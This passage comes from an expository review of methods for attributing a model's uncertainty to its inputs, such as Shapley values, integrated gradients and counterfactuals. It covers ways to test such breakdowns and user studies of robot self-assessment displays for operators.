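A designer can turn this into a list of factors in two ways. The first is to show only the variances, 4 for slope and 1 for wind, which do not add up to the total. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) defines uncertainty attribution this way. The second is to divide each covariance equally between its two inputs, which gives 2 for slope and −1 for wind. These values add up to the total, but the −1 implies that wind reduces uncertainty, even though the models disagree about its effect.

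Bley and colleagues compared both versions with other methods on seven data sets, using ensembles of ten networks. They replaced the inputs one at a time with plausible random values, starting with the one with the largest share, and scored how quickly the uncertainty fell, with lower scores for faster falls. The comparison includes two methods based on gradients. Sensitivity analysis takes the slope of the uncertainty with respect to each input. *Integrated gradients* adds up such slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, so that its parts sum to the difference in uncertainty between the two inputs.

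| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Variances only | 0.269 |
| Variances and covariances | 0.284 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.303 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 |

The variances and covariances in this table come from explanations that trace each prediction back through the network's layers. The list whose entries do not add up to the total uncertainty scored better than the additive ones. Bley and colleagues suggest that the joint effect of two inputs is hard to assign to either of them, and that it becomes unreliable once other inputs have changed. On one of the seven data sets, however, sampled Shapley values did best.

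Sensitivity analysis can miss a factor that causes uncertainty. If an image is already so blurred that more blur makes no difference, the slope is zero, and the method attributes none of the uncertainty to blur.

Attributions of this kind can also show a designer what data to collect. Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female, using no pictures of people wearing glasses. They then trained it further on pictures with glasses and examined the 100 such pictures for which uncertainty fell most. In these pictures, the original ensemble's uncertainty came mainly from the glasses, and the glasses' share of the uncertainty fell after the extra training. Accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.2%.

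Another option is to build the uncertainty estimate from parts. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), a model tries to reconstruct each feature of a patient's record, and the uncertainty estimate combines the errors, so each feature's error explains its part of the estimate. In one version, errors in features that matter little to the prediction get less weight. Such a breakdown describes the estimate exactly by construction, but the estimate itself may still be poor.

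### What change would make the model confident?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a changed input that would have led to a different output. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) applies the idea to uncertainty by looking for a similar input that the model would be confident about. For the delivery robot, the result might be the same camera image with a sharper kerb.

The difficulty is that a computer can make a model confident by changing an image in ways that no real camera would produce. The method therefore uses a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic inputs from a short list of numbers called a latent code. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

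1. Find a code that reproduces the original image.
2. Generate an image from the code and calculate the classifier's uncertainty about it.
3. Adjust the code to reduce the uncertainty, with a penalty for moving away from the original image.
4. Repeat until the result stops improving, and show how the final image differs from the original.

The designer has to train the generative model, and Bley and colleagues point out that its biases can affect the explanation. For example, if its training images rarely included snow, the model may remove snow from an image only because it cannot generate it.

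Usually, more than one change to the input would make the model confident. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of confident alternatives within a fixed distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) supports offering several because some suggestions are useless to the person who receives them. Nobody can change their age, for instance. A robot's operator can't make the terrain less steep, but she may be able to wait for daylight.

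Gradient-based searches like this one can stop at a poor solution and return a much larger change than necessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods that guarantee the smallest possible change. These work particularly well for ensembles of decision trees. Designers can also add constraints, such as keeping certain inputs fixed. The surveyed methods look for input changes that alter the predicted class, so a designer would have to replace that requirement with a limit on uncertainty.

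A counterfactual seems more useful for making a decision than a list of shares, because it describes a change. But the change is to the model's input, not to the world. If the robot would be confident with a sharper image, wiping the lens will help only if dirt, rather than fog, caused the blur. The sharper image might also make the model confident that the delivery will fail. A display with a separate score for each action avoids both problems when the designer knows the available actions.

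### What the shares cost to compute

The Shapley formula requires the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new input. Five inputs have only 32 coalitions, but 40 have about a trillion. For general models, the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

Vidal and Ferry describe two widely used ways to reduce the computation. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of coalitions and estimates the shares by weighted regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact shares quickly, but only for one definition of a coalition's value.

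Sampling gives a rough answer much sooner than a precise one. The formula gives the most weight to individual coalitions that are very small or very large. Watson and colleagues calculate that, with 40 inputs, about 0.1% of the coalitions account for half of the total weight, but reaching 90% takes more than half of the coalitions.

Koenen and colleagues instead combined inputs into groups. Their electricity forecasts used 87 numbers, mostly past consumption, which they sorted into six groups such as "last 24 hours" and "month", leaving 64 coalitions. For each coalition they filled in the missing inputs in 25 ways and simulated 1,000 possible futures for each, so explaining one forecast took 1.6 million simulations. A robot could hardly run that many before every delivery. Grouping also suits a display, since an operator can do little with 87 separate shares. But the designer has to choose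 the groups in advance, and the breakdown can't separate causes within a group.

The simplest method takes the filled-in values at random from other cases, which can combine a summer temperature with a snow-covered road. The model then makes a prediction for a situation that never occurs, and its uncertainty there affects the shares. Methods that account for how the inputs are related avoid this, but they require a model of those relationships. In simulations by Watson and colleagues, such methods tended to do better when the inputs were correlated, though none was always best.

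Gradient methods usually take less computation because they need no coalitions. Integrated gradients still has to run the model at many points along its path, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this takes too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

### A case from automated driving

Automated vehicles have to predict where pedestrians and other vehicles will go. By 2021, researchers had reported good results from several prediction models and attributed them partly to the models' reasoning about how people and vehicles react to one another. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used Shapley values to check this explanation.

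They divided the model's prediction error, rather than its uncertainty, among the past path of the pedestrian or vehicle whose movement the model predicts and each of its neighbours. To leave out a neighbour, they removed it from the scene, and to leave out the past path, they replaced it with that of someone standing still. Because different scenes have different neighbours, they summarised each scene by the neighbour that contributed most. They also added random neighbours from other scenes or times, which should contribute nothing.

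On three common collections of pedestrian and traffic recordings, the real neighbours contributed almost nothing, about as little as the random ones. The models relied on the past path alone. Removing all the neighbours confirmed this. For Trajectron++, one of the leading models at the time, the results were:

| Recordings | Average error with neighbours | Average error without neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
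| Street traffic in Boston and Singapore | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Basketball games | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The basketball result shows that the model could learn to use neighbours when they mattered enough, but they apparently mattered too rarely in the traffic recordings for it to do so.

A share of zero can therefore mean either that the neighbour doesn't affect the person's path or that the model has failed to learn that it does. Shares of uncertainty have the same ambiguity. If a vehicle's display gives no share to a child beside the road, the supervisor can't tell from the display whether the child is irrelevant to the forecast or the model ignores everyone at the roadside.

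Makansi and colleagues could measure prediction error because they had records of where everyone went. A vehicle on the road doesn't have this information when it makes a forecast, so their method suits tests before deployment more than a live display. Entropy can be calculated from the forecast alone, so the games of Koenen and colleagues can divide the uncertainty of a whole predicted path without the true one. They name path prediction in autonomous systems as an example of the forecasts they have in mind, but their experiments used bicycle rentals and electricity consumption.

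## How can we tell whether a breakdown is correct?

A robot might show a 30% risk of failure and attribute most of it to the lens. Whether such a breakdown is correct involves three questions. For example, if a vehicle's model ignores everyone at the roadside, a display that gives a child there a share of zero describes the model accurately but misrepresents the street.

| Question | What has to be true | How it could be false |
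| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The lens raised the robot's risk estimate | The slope raised it |
| Calibration | About 30 of every 100 such trips fail | 60 of them fail |
| Causal use | Cleaning the lens would make failure less likely | The blur comes from fog |

Most published tests measure faithfulness, because a designer can run them with only the model and some inputs. Testing calibration requires records of real failures, and testing causal use requires someone to act on the breakdown and observe the result.

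### Changing one cause at a time

A designer can change one thing about the robot or its task and check whether the matching factor moves in the right direction. Israelsen and colleagues list how they expect FaMSeC's grades to respond to five changes in the doughnut delivery.

| Change | Expected effect |
| --- | --- |
| The truck tries the task for the first time, but its goals match the dispatcher's perfectly | Alignment with user intent rises, past experience falls |
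| The dispatcher's wishes are unclear, and the truck did badly on this map before | Alignment and past experience both fall |
| The model divides time and space more finely | Model quality rises |
| The solver simulates more possible futures | Solver quality rises |
| The truck must make a detour, or has less time | Outcome assessment falls |

These results are expected but have not been observed. The last two rows are the easiest to test because they concern the two grades that have formulas. The first two rows each change two things at once, so a designer should test each change separately.

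A change meant to improve one grade can also affect others, as when a finer model lowers the solver's grade. The designer therefore has to write down beforehand which other grades may move, or she could excuse any unexpected movement afterwards. The table also gives only the direction of each change, so a solver grade that rose from 0.43 to 0.44 after a tenfold increase in computing would pass.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* automates this kind of test for breakdowns by input feature. One of its data sets describes wines by 11 measured properties. The researchers set one property of a wine to four standard deviations above that property's average, then checked whether it moved up the ranking of uncertainty sources. The score is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank. Moving from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and dropping from first to third scores −2.

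With 11 properties, a method that always moved the altered property to first place would average 0.73 on this scale, while one that ranked the properties at random would average about −0.65, not zero. Integrated gradients scored 0.72, which is almost perfect, and sampled Shapley values scored −0.50, which is close to random. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input, scored −2.01.

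However, the test is easy for integrated gradients. The researchers used the variance method of Bley and colleagues, under which a feature's share grows with the square of its value if the models are linear. A feature that moves from one standard deviation above average to four therefore gets 16 times the share.

The researchers inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits. The average score was negative for all four methods they tried, ranging from −0.14 to −0.44. They could not tell whether the attributions were wrong or the test was flawed.

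### Planting noise of known origin

Iversen and colleagues built a data set with known sources of noise. Of its 75 input features, 70 determined the average outcome and the other five determined only how widely outcomes varied around it. They trained a network on 32,000 cases to predict both the average and the variance, then used several methods to explain the variance.

They scored each method on rank accuracy, the share of the five true causes that appear in the method's top five, and mass accuracy, the share of its total attribution that falls on the true causes. A method that spread its attribution evenly would have a mass accuracy of 7% (5 out of 75), and a random ranking would have a rank accuracy of 7% on average.

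| Method | Rank accuracy, attributions averaged over 200 cases | Mass accuracy, same average | Rank accuracy in single cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values of the predicted variance | 100% | 54% | 70% |
| Integrated gradients of the predicted variance | 100% | 44% | 38% |
| Entropy method of Watson and colleagues | 55% | 10% | 49% |
| CLUE (counterfactuals) | 5% | 7% | 7% |

The last column is the most relevant to an operator, who sees the breakdown for one trip rather than an average over 200. Integrated gradients found all five causes on average but fewer than two in a typical case. CLUE did much better on the 200 most uncertain cases, where its rank accuracy was 85%. However, it spread its attribution almost evenly, with a mass accuracy of 8%.

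A method can do well on one kind of data and badly on another. In a second benchmark, each image contained a white digit that set the average outcome and a grey digit that set its spread. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, placed 94% of the attribution on the grey digit, while integrated gradients placed only 38% there.

A planted-noise test evaluates the model and the explanation together. If the network never learns that a feature affects the spread, even a faithful explanation will leave that feature out. Iversen and colleagues therefore checked first that their models' uncertainty estimates were well calibrated and predicted errors. Their noise features were also unusually easy to separate from the rest because they affected only the spread, while a dirty lens would probably affect the average outcome too.

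### Removing inputs and repeating the calculation

When nobody knows the true causes, a designer can still test a breakdown by removing the top-ranked inputs and seeing how the uncertainty changes, as Bley and colleagues did. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* ran this test alongside others, and its results for the wine data show how little this test can reveal. The models were variants of one network with randomly chosen neurons switched off.

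| Test | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement in ranking when repeated (1 is best) | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Removal of top-ranked inputs (lower is better) | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

When the researchers repeated the calculation for the same wine with different random seeds, the sampled Shapley values ranked the properties in an unrelated order each time. Their score on the removal test was still only 9% worse than that of integrated gradients, so the test hardly distinguished a repeatable ranking from an arbitrary one. One reason may be that removing a feature can create an input unlike anything in the training data, which adds uncertainty when the test is meant to measure a reduction.

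A random ranking is a useful control. In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), blurring the image regions that a random map selected did not reduce the model's uncertainty. If blurring the regions that a real method selected does reduce it, that is evidence for the method.

The sampled Shapley values were also the most stable under small input changes, probably because their shares were nearly equal. A stability test can expose an unreliable breakdown, but passing it is not evidence that a breakdown is correct, because a display that always gave every factor the same share would be perfectly stable and useless.

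These results do not count against Shapley values in general. The variance method measures how explanations differ between models, and random sampling adds further differences. Shapley values did better than any other method on the tabular data when Iversen and colleagues applied them directly to a single predicted variance.

Breakdowns may also be least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is high, which is when the operator needs them most. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added meaningless random features to several data sets and computed Shapley-based explanations of the models' predictions. When epistemic uncertainty was high, the explanations attributed much more to the meaningless features and were fragile under slight changes to the inputs. The experiment explained predictions rather than uncertainty, but uncertainty breakdowns may have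 the same weakness, so designers should test them separately on unfamiliar cases.

### One model, several sets of Shapley values

Even when the shares are calculated exactly, they depend on a choice of definition. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the Shapley rule gives a unique answer only after someone decides what it means for a feature to be absent.

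Suppose the robot estimates a 50% risk of failure when the camera image is blurred and 10% when it is clear, and uses no other information. Half of all days, including today, are wet, and the image is blurred on exactly those days.

| What replaces an absent input | Share of rain | Share of blur | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its value on a chosen dry, clear day | 0 | 40 points | Why is the estimate higher than on that day? |
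| Its values on past trips, drawn independently of today's other readings | 0 | 20 points | Why is the estimate higher than average? |
| Its values on past trips that match today's known readings | 10 points | 10 points | What does each reading tell an observer about the estimate? |

In the last version, rain gets half of the total although the robot's estimate doesn't use it, because anyone who knows it is raining can infer the blur. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The version based on matching records gave the seven unused features non-zero shares. Such a share would mislead an auditor checking that a model ignores some feature.

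Matching records also works poorly when sensor readings are precise. If no past trip had a slope of exactly 7.31 degrees, today's trip is the only match once the slope is known. If every other reading is unique too, whichever reading comes first gets the whole difference, so averaging over all orders gives every reading the same share. Designers can count nearby values as matches, but the shares then depend on how close a value must be to count.

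A well-chosen baseline can make a breakdown more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan by comparing the applicant with someone of the same age, so that the breakdown attributes the rejection only to things the applicant can change. For a robot's operator, the baseline could be the current street and weather with a clean lens.

Methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Suppose a robot has enough charge for five deliveries but only one parcel, so it can make one delivery, and the baseline is no charge and no parcels. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the parcel, which is the limiting resource. The Shapley value gives half to each, because neither is any use without the other. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for its version of this example, but its own formula gives 0.5 each.)

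### Two blurred cameras

A breakdown can mislead an operator who wants to know what to clean, even if its baseline is fixed and its calculation is exact. Suppose both of a robot's cameras are blurred, and its risk of failure would be 5% if both were clean. In one design, the robot needs two clear images to judge distance, so the risk rises by 40 percentage points whether one camera is blurred or both are. In another design, one clear image is enough, so the risk rises only when both cameras are blurred.

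| | Needs both cameras | Needs only one camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk with both clean | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with one blurred | 45% | 5% |
| Risk with both blurred | 45% | 45% |
| Shapley share of each camera | 20 points | 20 points |
| Risk removed by cleaning one camera | 0 | 40 points |

The two robots would show the same breakdown, even though cleaning one camera would completely fix the second robot's problem and wouldn't help the first at all.

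This mistake can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the operator of the first robot has time to clean only one camera, cleaning it subtracts 1 from the payoff, and a success is again worth 10 and a failure −20. If she reads the shares as effects, she expects cleaning to reduce the risk from 45% to 25%, which would make the trip worth 1.5 on average. The risk actually stays at 45%, so she loses 4.5 on average and would have done better to cancel the trip.

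A designer could add a value for the pair, equal to the effect of both blurs together minus the sum of their separate effects. This value is −40 points for the first robot and +40 for the second. Alternatively, the display could show the risk after each possible cleaning.

The first robot also shows why two reasonable tests of faithfulness can contradict each other. Suppose a steep street raises its total risk by another 10 points, to 55%. One explanation names the left camera, and another names the slope.

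- *Sufficiency* keeps only the named problem and fixes the rest. The left camera alone gives a risk of 45% and the slope alone gives 15%, so the camera explains the 55% better.
- *Comprehensiveness* fixes only the named problem. Cleaning the left camera leaves the risk at 55%, while avoiding the slope lowers it to 45%, so the slope is the better explanation.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third test, *infidelity*, which checks whether the shares predict how the output changes when the inputs change, can also disagree with them. They argue that designers must justify their choice of test by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. An operator who can fix one thing before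 departure needs an explanation that passes the comprehensiveness test. An engineer who wants to know which faults are dangerous by themselves would care more about sufficiency.

### Comparing the breakdown with what happens

Even a faithful breakdown is worthless if the uncertainty estimate it explains is worthless. To test the link between breakdown and estimate, Iversen and colleagues added noise to the three features that each method ranked highest. If those features carry the information about uncertainty, the predicted variance should then correlate less with the model's actual errors. On the artificial data, the correlation fell by about 0.16 for Shapley values of the variance, but only by 0.01 for CLUE. On a data set of 1,599 red wines, it hardly changed for any method. Iversen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, which makes uncertainty hard to learn and therefore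 hard to explain.

Acting on a cause identified in a breakdown is a stricter test, but researchers rarely try it. Bley and colleagues came close when they retrained their face classifiers with the missing pictures of glasses added, and the uncertainty attributed to glasses fell. When they repeated the experiment with hats, the uncertainty attributed to hats also fell, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%. But they had removed those pictures themselves, and they did not compare the results with adding the same number of other pictures.

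A model can be poorly informed about a region because it has few examples from there or because the examples are noisy. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) proposes estimates that separate these two causes, so that a designer can decide whether to collect more data or reduce the noise, for instance by correcting labels or measuring more features. To test the estimates, the designer could try both remedies in both kinds of region and compare the results.

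The delivery robot needs the same design. On trips with a 30% risk, the operator would clean the lens on a random half, whatever cause the display named. If the display is always right, and cleaning works as in the earlier example, the failure rates would be:

| Cause on the display | Not cleaned | Cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens | 30% | 5% |
| Slope | 30% | 30% |

If the display named a cause at random, cleaning would lower the rate from 30% to 17.5% in both rows. An experimenter who looked only at trips where the display named the lens would still see a large improvement, and might credit the breakdown. The evidence for the breakdown is the difference between the rows in how much cleaning lowers the rate. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the table with 80% probability takes about 85 trips in each of the four groups.

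### When pointing to the right place is enough

A designer might argue that the shares don't need to be correct, because the breakdown only has to direct the operator to the right part of the robot. Results from Iversen and colleagues give this some support. Shapley values put all five true causes at the top of the averaged list, although only 54% of the attribution went to them.

The defence works when the operator can check the named part before acting on it. Suppose one of four parts is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and inspecting a part takes a minute and always shows whether it is faulty. Without a breakdown, she needs 2.5 inspections on average. If the display names the right part 70% of the time, and she checks the others in random order when it is wrong, she needs 1.6. The display saves time if it is right more than 25% of the time, much less than the 87% required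 in the lens example, where the operator acted on the named cause without checking it.

A breakdown should still be compared with a sensible routine. If the lens accounts for 70% of all faults, an operator with only a single score can always check the lens first and be right 70% of the time, so a breakdown that is right equally often gives her no advantage.

Showing an operator where to look is not enough if she can't inspect the cause, such as a gap in the training data, if she stops looking after the first fault, or if she needs to know how much a repair will help. When two cameras are blurred, for example, the breakdown correctly directs her to both lenses, but she can't tell from it whether cleaning one would be enough. A designer who intends a breakdown only as a guide to inspection should therefore name the parts to inspect and leave out the points, since an operator could mistake "20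 points" for the effect of a repair.

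## Do operators of robots and automated vehicles do better with a breakdown?

Operators have made better decisions with a robot's self-assessment than without one. It is much less clear that several grades help them more than a single score, because most experiments compared a report with no report.

### Approving doughnut deliveries

The largest experiment on FaMSeC reports used the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang. Israelsen ran it for his 2019 dissertation with 255 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person acted as dispatcher for 40 deliveries. For each delivery, they saw a road map with the destination and the starting points of the truck and the gang, then approved or cancelled the trip. They received a reward if an approved delivery arrived, a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck, and a light penalty if they cancelled.

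The truck could show its grades for outcome assessment and solver quality, translated from numbers into words. A control group saw only the maps. Israelsen and colleagues report that dispatchers who saw both grades completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups. This alone is weak evidence of better decisions, because approving all 40 trips would maximize deliveries but also lose the most trucks. The total score is a better measure because it includes the penalties. Israelsen and Ahmed report that showing either grade or both had a strong positive effect on the score and hardly changed how long people took to decide.

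The choice of maps probably made the grades more useful than they would be in ordinary dispatching. The researchers generated 500 random road networks and dropped 159 because the roads were too dense for people to take in or the truck started right next to its destination or to the gang. When the truck starts that close, a dispatcher can often see from the map what to do. A company's real deliveries would include many such easy decisions, where a display makes no difference.

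Reported trust was only slightly higher among people who saw both grades. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this as reasonable calibration, because the task was difficult and a large rise would have been unjustified. They may be right, but trust would also rise only slightly if people hardly considered the grades when they judged the truck. The study measured trust with follow-up surveys. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask about trust for each trip and check whether it was higher on trips the truck was likely to complete.

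### One grade or two?

This experiment is evidence about breakdowns only if some groups saw just one grade. Neither paper lists the groups, but the wording suggests that some almost certainly did. Israelsen and colleagues describe the reports as outcome assessment "and/or" solver quality, and they compare the people who saw both with "other groups", so the control group was not the only other group. The two papers' accounts are consistent if one grade helped and two grades helped more.

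The papers give no group sizes or effect sizes either. With four equal groups, each would have had about 64 people, and a difference between two groups would need to be at least a third of a standard deviation to be significant. The second grade may therefore have helped noticeably, but this estimate is based on a guess about the groups and assumes that Israelsen compared them in pairs.

Even so, the result does not show that a breakdown is better than a single score, because people with two grades also had more information. Suppose a completed delivery is worth 10 to the dispatcher, a capture costs 20 and a cancellation costs 1. Approving a trip is then better than cancelling it if the chance of success is above 63%. Suppose also that these four kinds of trip are equally common:

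| Outcome grade | Solver grade | Chance of success | Best decision | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 90% | Approve | 7 |
| Good | Poor | 50% | Cancel | −1 |
| Poor | Good | 40% | Cancel | −1 |
| Poor | Poor | 20% | Cancel | −1 |

A dispatcher who sees both grades averages 1 per trip. One who sees only the outcome grade averages 0, because they approve every trip graded "good" and only 70% of those succeed. But a dispatcher who sees only the number in the third column, which is calculated from both grades, also averages 1. As far as the two papers describe the groups, none of them saw a number like this.

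The outcome grade already reflects poor planning, so it is not obvious why the solver grade would add anything in this task. It may help to separate trips that have the same coarse outcome label but quite different chances of success. Israelsen and colleagues also ran one simulated delivery on each of the 341 remaining maps, and successes were more common where both grades were high. However, the same pattern would appear if the solver grade added no useful information and the two grades tended to rise together.

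Another reason Israelsen and colleagues recommend showing the two grades together is that a dispatcher can then tell a hard map from an unfinished plan. This distinction would help a dispatcher who could give the truck another minute to plan, but the dispatchers in the experiment could only approve or cancel. The study may therefore have underestimated how much a breakdown can help an operator with more options.

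### How many operators a direct comparison would need

A gain from a breakdown over a single score may be hard to detect. In the earlier dirty-lens example, naming the cause was worth 0.5 more per trip than the score alone. A failure is worth 30 less than a success, so if each operator made 40 such trips, luck alone would give the operators' average results a standard deviation of about 1.8. An experimenter would need about 200 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.5. With 64 in each group, she could reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 or more.

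A simulation can avoid this problem because the experimenter can run every delivery thousands of times and score each decision by its average result. An operator who approves a trip with a 90% chance of success gets the same credit whether or not the gang catches the truck. The remaining variation comes from people's decisions, which the experiment is meant to study.

### A robot with a single grade

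In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested outcome assessment by itself. The results are often relevant to FaMSeC as a whole, but they are evidence about a single score because the robot reported only one factor.

In the study, 155 people on Mechanical Turk each helped a simulated robot across a grid. Driving into a crater ended the trip. When the robot drove itself, debris disturbed its steering and could send it to a neighbouring square. The map showed only the area around the robot and the places it had already explored. At any moment, people could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the trip.

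Each person made about eight trips. Before half of them, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some people got informed reports, which the robot calculated from 100 simulated trips. Others got a label that the computer picked at random from the five. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. One version always followed its planned policy, and the other did so only half the time and otherwise moved in a random direction.

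Trips ended in failure less often with informed reports than with none (p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues describe the size of the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. This statistic measures the association between two categories on a scale from 0 to 1. For a comparison of two conditions, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

where χ² is the test statistic and n is the number of cases. The printed values, 19.8 and 904 trips, give 0.15 rather than 0.22, so the effect seems to be smaller than the paper states.

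The test also treats the 904 trips as independent, although each person contributed several. Trips by the same person tend to be similar, which makes the p-value too small. The finding would probably remain statistically significant after a correction, since the p-value would still be about 0.007 if the 904 trips held only as much information as 452 independent ones.

People also aborted more trips when they saw a report, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean more successes. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the reports gave people an idea of how difficult the trip would be. To find out which aborts were the right decision, the researchers could have simulated the rest of each aborted trip and checked whether the robot ended in a crater or arrived.

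Informed reports did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or its reliability (p = 0.25), even with one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a rise. The quality of the driving had a much larger effect. People rated the robot that drove well more than one standard deviation higher on capability and one standard deviation higher on reliability. They could watch the robot drive, and apparently based their trust more on that than on its reports. Conlon and colleagues suggest another explanation: the questionnaire may have led people to rate the robot's driving instead of its ability to assess itself.

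A second paper from the same year, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports better performance, more informed choices between manual and automatic driving, and increased trust. The project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under one study with 155 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence and not as a study and its replication. The first paper's weak results on trust are a reason to be careful with the second paper's claim that trust increased.

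### Who did the driving?

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues counted how many moves the robot and the person each made on a trip. They define *control proportion* as

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The measure is the number of moves the robot made minus the number the person made, divided by the total. It is 1 if the robot did all the driving and −1 if the person did. If the robot made 20 moves and the person made 10, it is 10/30, or about 0.33.

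People did more of the driving themselves after a report of "bad" or "very bad" than after one of the three better labels. A designer would want this when the reports are informed. But when Conlon and colleagues pooled all the reports, including the random ones, they found that people tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate.

Control proportion can therefore show that a report changed people's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the better or whether people took over at the right moment. Two people who each make 10 of 30 moves by hand both have a control proportion of 0.33, even if one steers the robot through the debris and the other steers it across open ground and lets it drive through the debris by itself.

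Comparing informed reports with random ones could have shown how much of the benefit comes from a report's content. Any report might make people more careful by reminding them that the robot can fail, in which case random reports would also reduce failures. Conlon and colleagues charted the outcomes with random reports but left them out of the significance test, so the main result compares informed reports only with no report. For a breakdown, the equivalent control would be a display with realistic but shuffled grades.

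Even the informed reports were probably wrong for some participants, because the robot calculated them by simulating its planned policy, and the paper mentions no adjustment for the version that moved at random half the time. Without one, those robots would have reported good confidence on trips where they were likely to wander into a crater. An outcome grade can't reveal this error. A separate grade for model quality could have done so once the robot had made a few moves that its model did not predict, but no group in the experiment saw one.

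### What "good confidence" was worth in points

People earned up to 5 points on each trip. They lost all 5 if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. If the robot drove all the way, the expected score was 5 points times the robot's chance of arriving.

The labels made it hard to use these rules. The robot received 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a crater and lost 1 for each move, and any total above zero counted as acceptable. Suppose a successful trip takes 30 moves and an unsuccessful one ends in a crater after 15. On the scale in the journal version of FaMSeC, the five labels would then mean roughly this:

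| Report | Chance of arriving | Points if the robot drives all the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very bad | Below 19% | Below 1 |
| Bad | 19–50% | 1–2.5 |
| Fair | 50–73% | 2.5–3.7 |
| Good | 73–92% | 3.7–4.6 |
| Very good | Above 92% | Above 4.6 |

Aborting leaves 2 points, so it is better than letting the robot drive all the way if the chance of arriving is below 40%. The range for "bad" includes 40%, so a person who reads "bad" can't tell whether the chance is above or below that. If steering by hand for ten moves would avoid all the danger, it leaves 4 points, which is better than leaving everything to the robot if the chance of arriving is below 80%. The range for "good" includes 80%.

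Showing the percentage would solve both problems without a breakdown. But to save the robot with ten manual moves, a person also has to know where to make them. A display that graded each part of the route separately would show this, unlike a single score for the whole trip.

In later work with a real robot, the same researchers also kept the five labels but set different boundaries between them. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a grade of 0.8 was "good" in the online study but "very good" on the later display. An operator who had learned what the labels meant on one display would misread the other.

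### Two grades on a real robot

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes the later display, which showed two factors, outcome assessment and model quality, for a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal within 100 seconds. When a cardboard box blocked the robot's path, the unexpected stop lowered the model-quality grade, which triggered a new outcome assessment. The display then showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot around the box by remote control and handed control back. The display changed to "very good confidence", and the robot drove on to the goal.

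The paper's first author, who had helped build the system, was the supervisor in all ten runs. The work demonstrates that the parts work together, though Israelsen and colleagues list it among the human studies with similar findings. It includes no comparison with a single score or an empty display, and full studies with participants are still needed, according to the paper.

The demonstration suggests one practical reason to show both factors. In the paper's simulations, checking model quality took about 0.003 seconds, while a new outcome assessment took about 46 seconds. A supervisor who sees both grades can notice almost immediately that something is wrong and learn later how serious it is. If she sees only the outcome grade, she may keep trusting an old value until the new assessment is ready. But a designer could get much of this benefit with a single score by marking it as out of date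 whenever model quality drops.

The model quality grade also changed as intended in separate tests on the real robot, with 20 runs per condition. It averaged 0.91 when the robot's model was accurate, 0.60 when its movements were unexpectedly noisy and 0.26 when something unexpectedly blocked the path. A supervisor who saw a grade of 0.4 would know that the robot's predictions were unreliable, but she would have to look at the video to find out why, since a very noisy floor and a partly blocked path might both produce that grade.

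The researchers have since studied other people in the supervisor's role. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a real robot that updated its self-assessment as it explored an area. The participants also had other tasks, so the researchers could examine how people divided their attention. The page describing the study gives no results. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) continues this research at the Mars Desert Research Station, a site for simulated Mars missions.

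### Drivers who are doing something else

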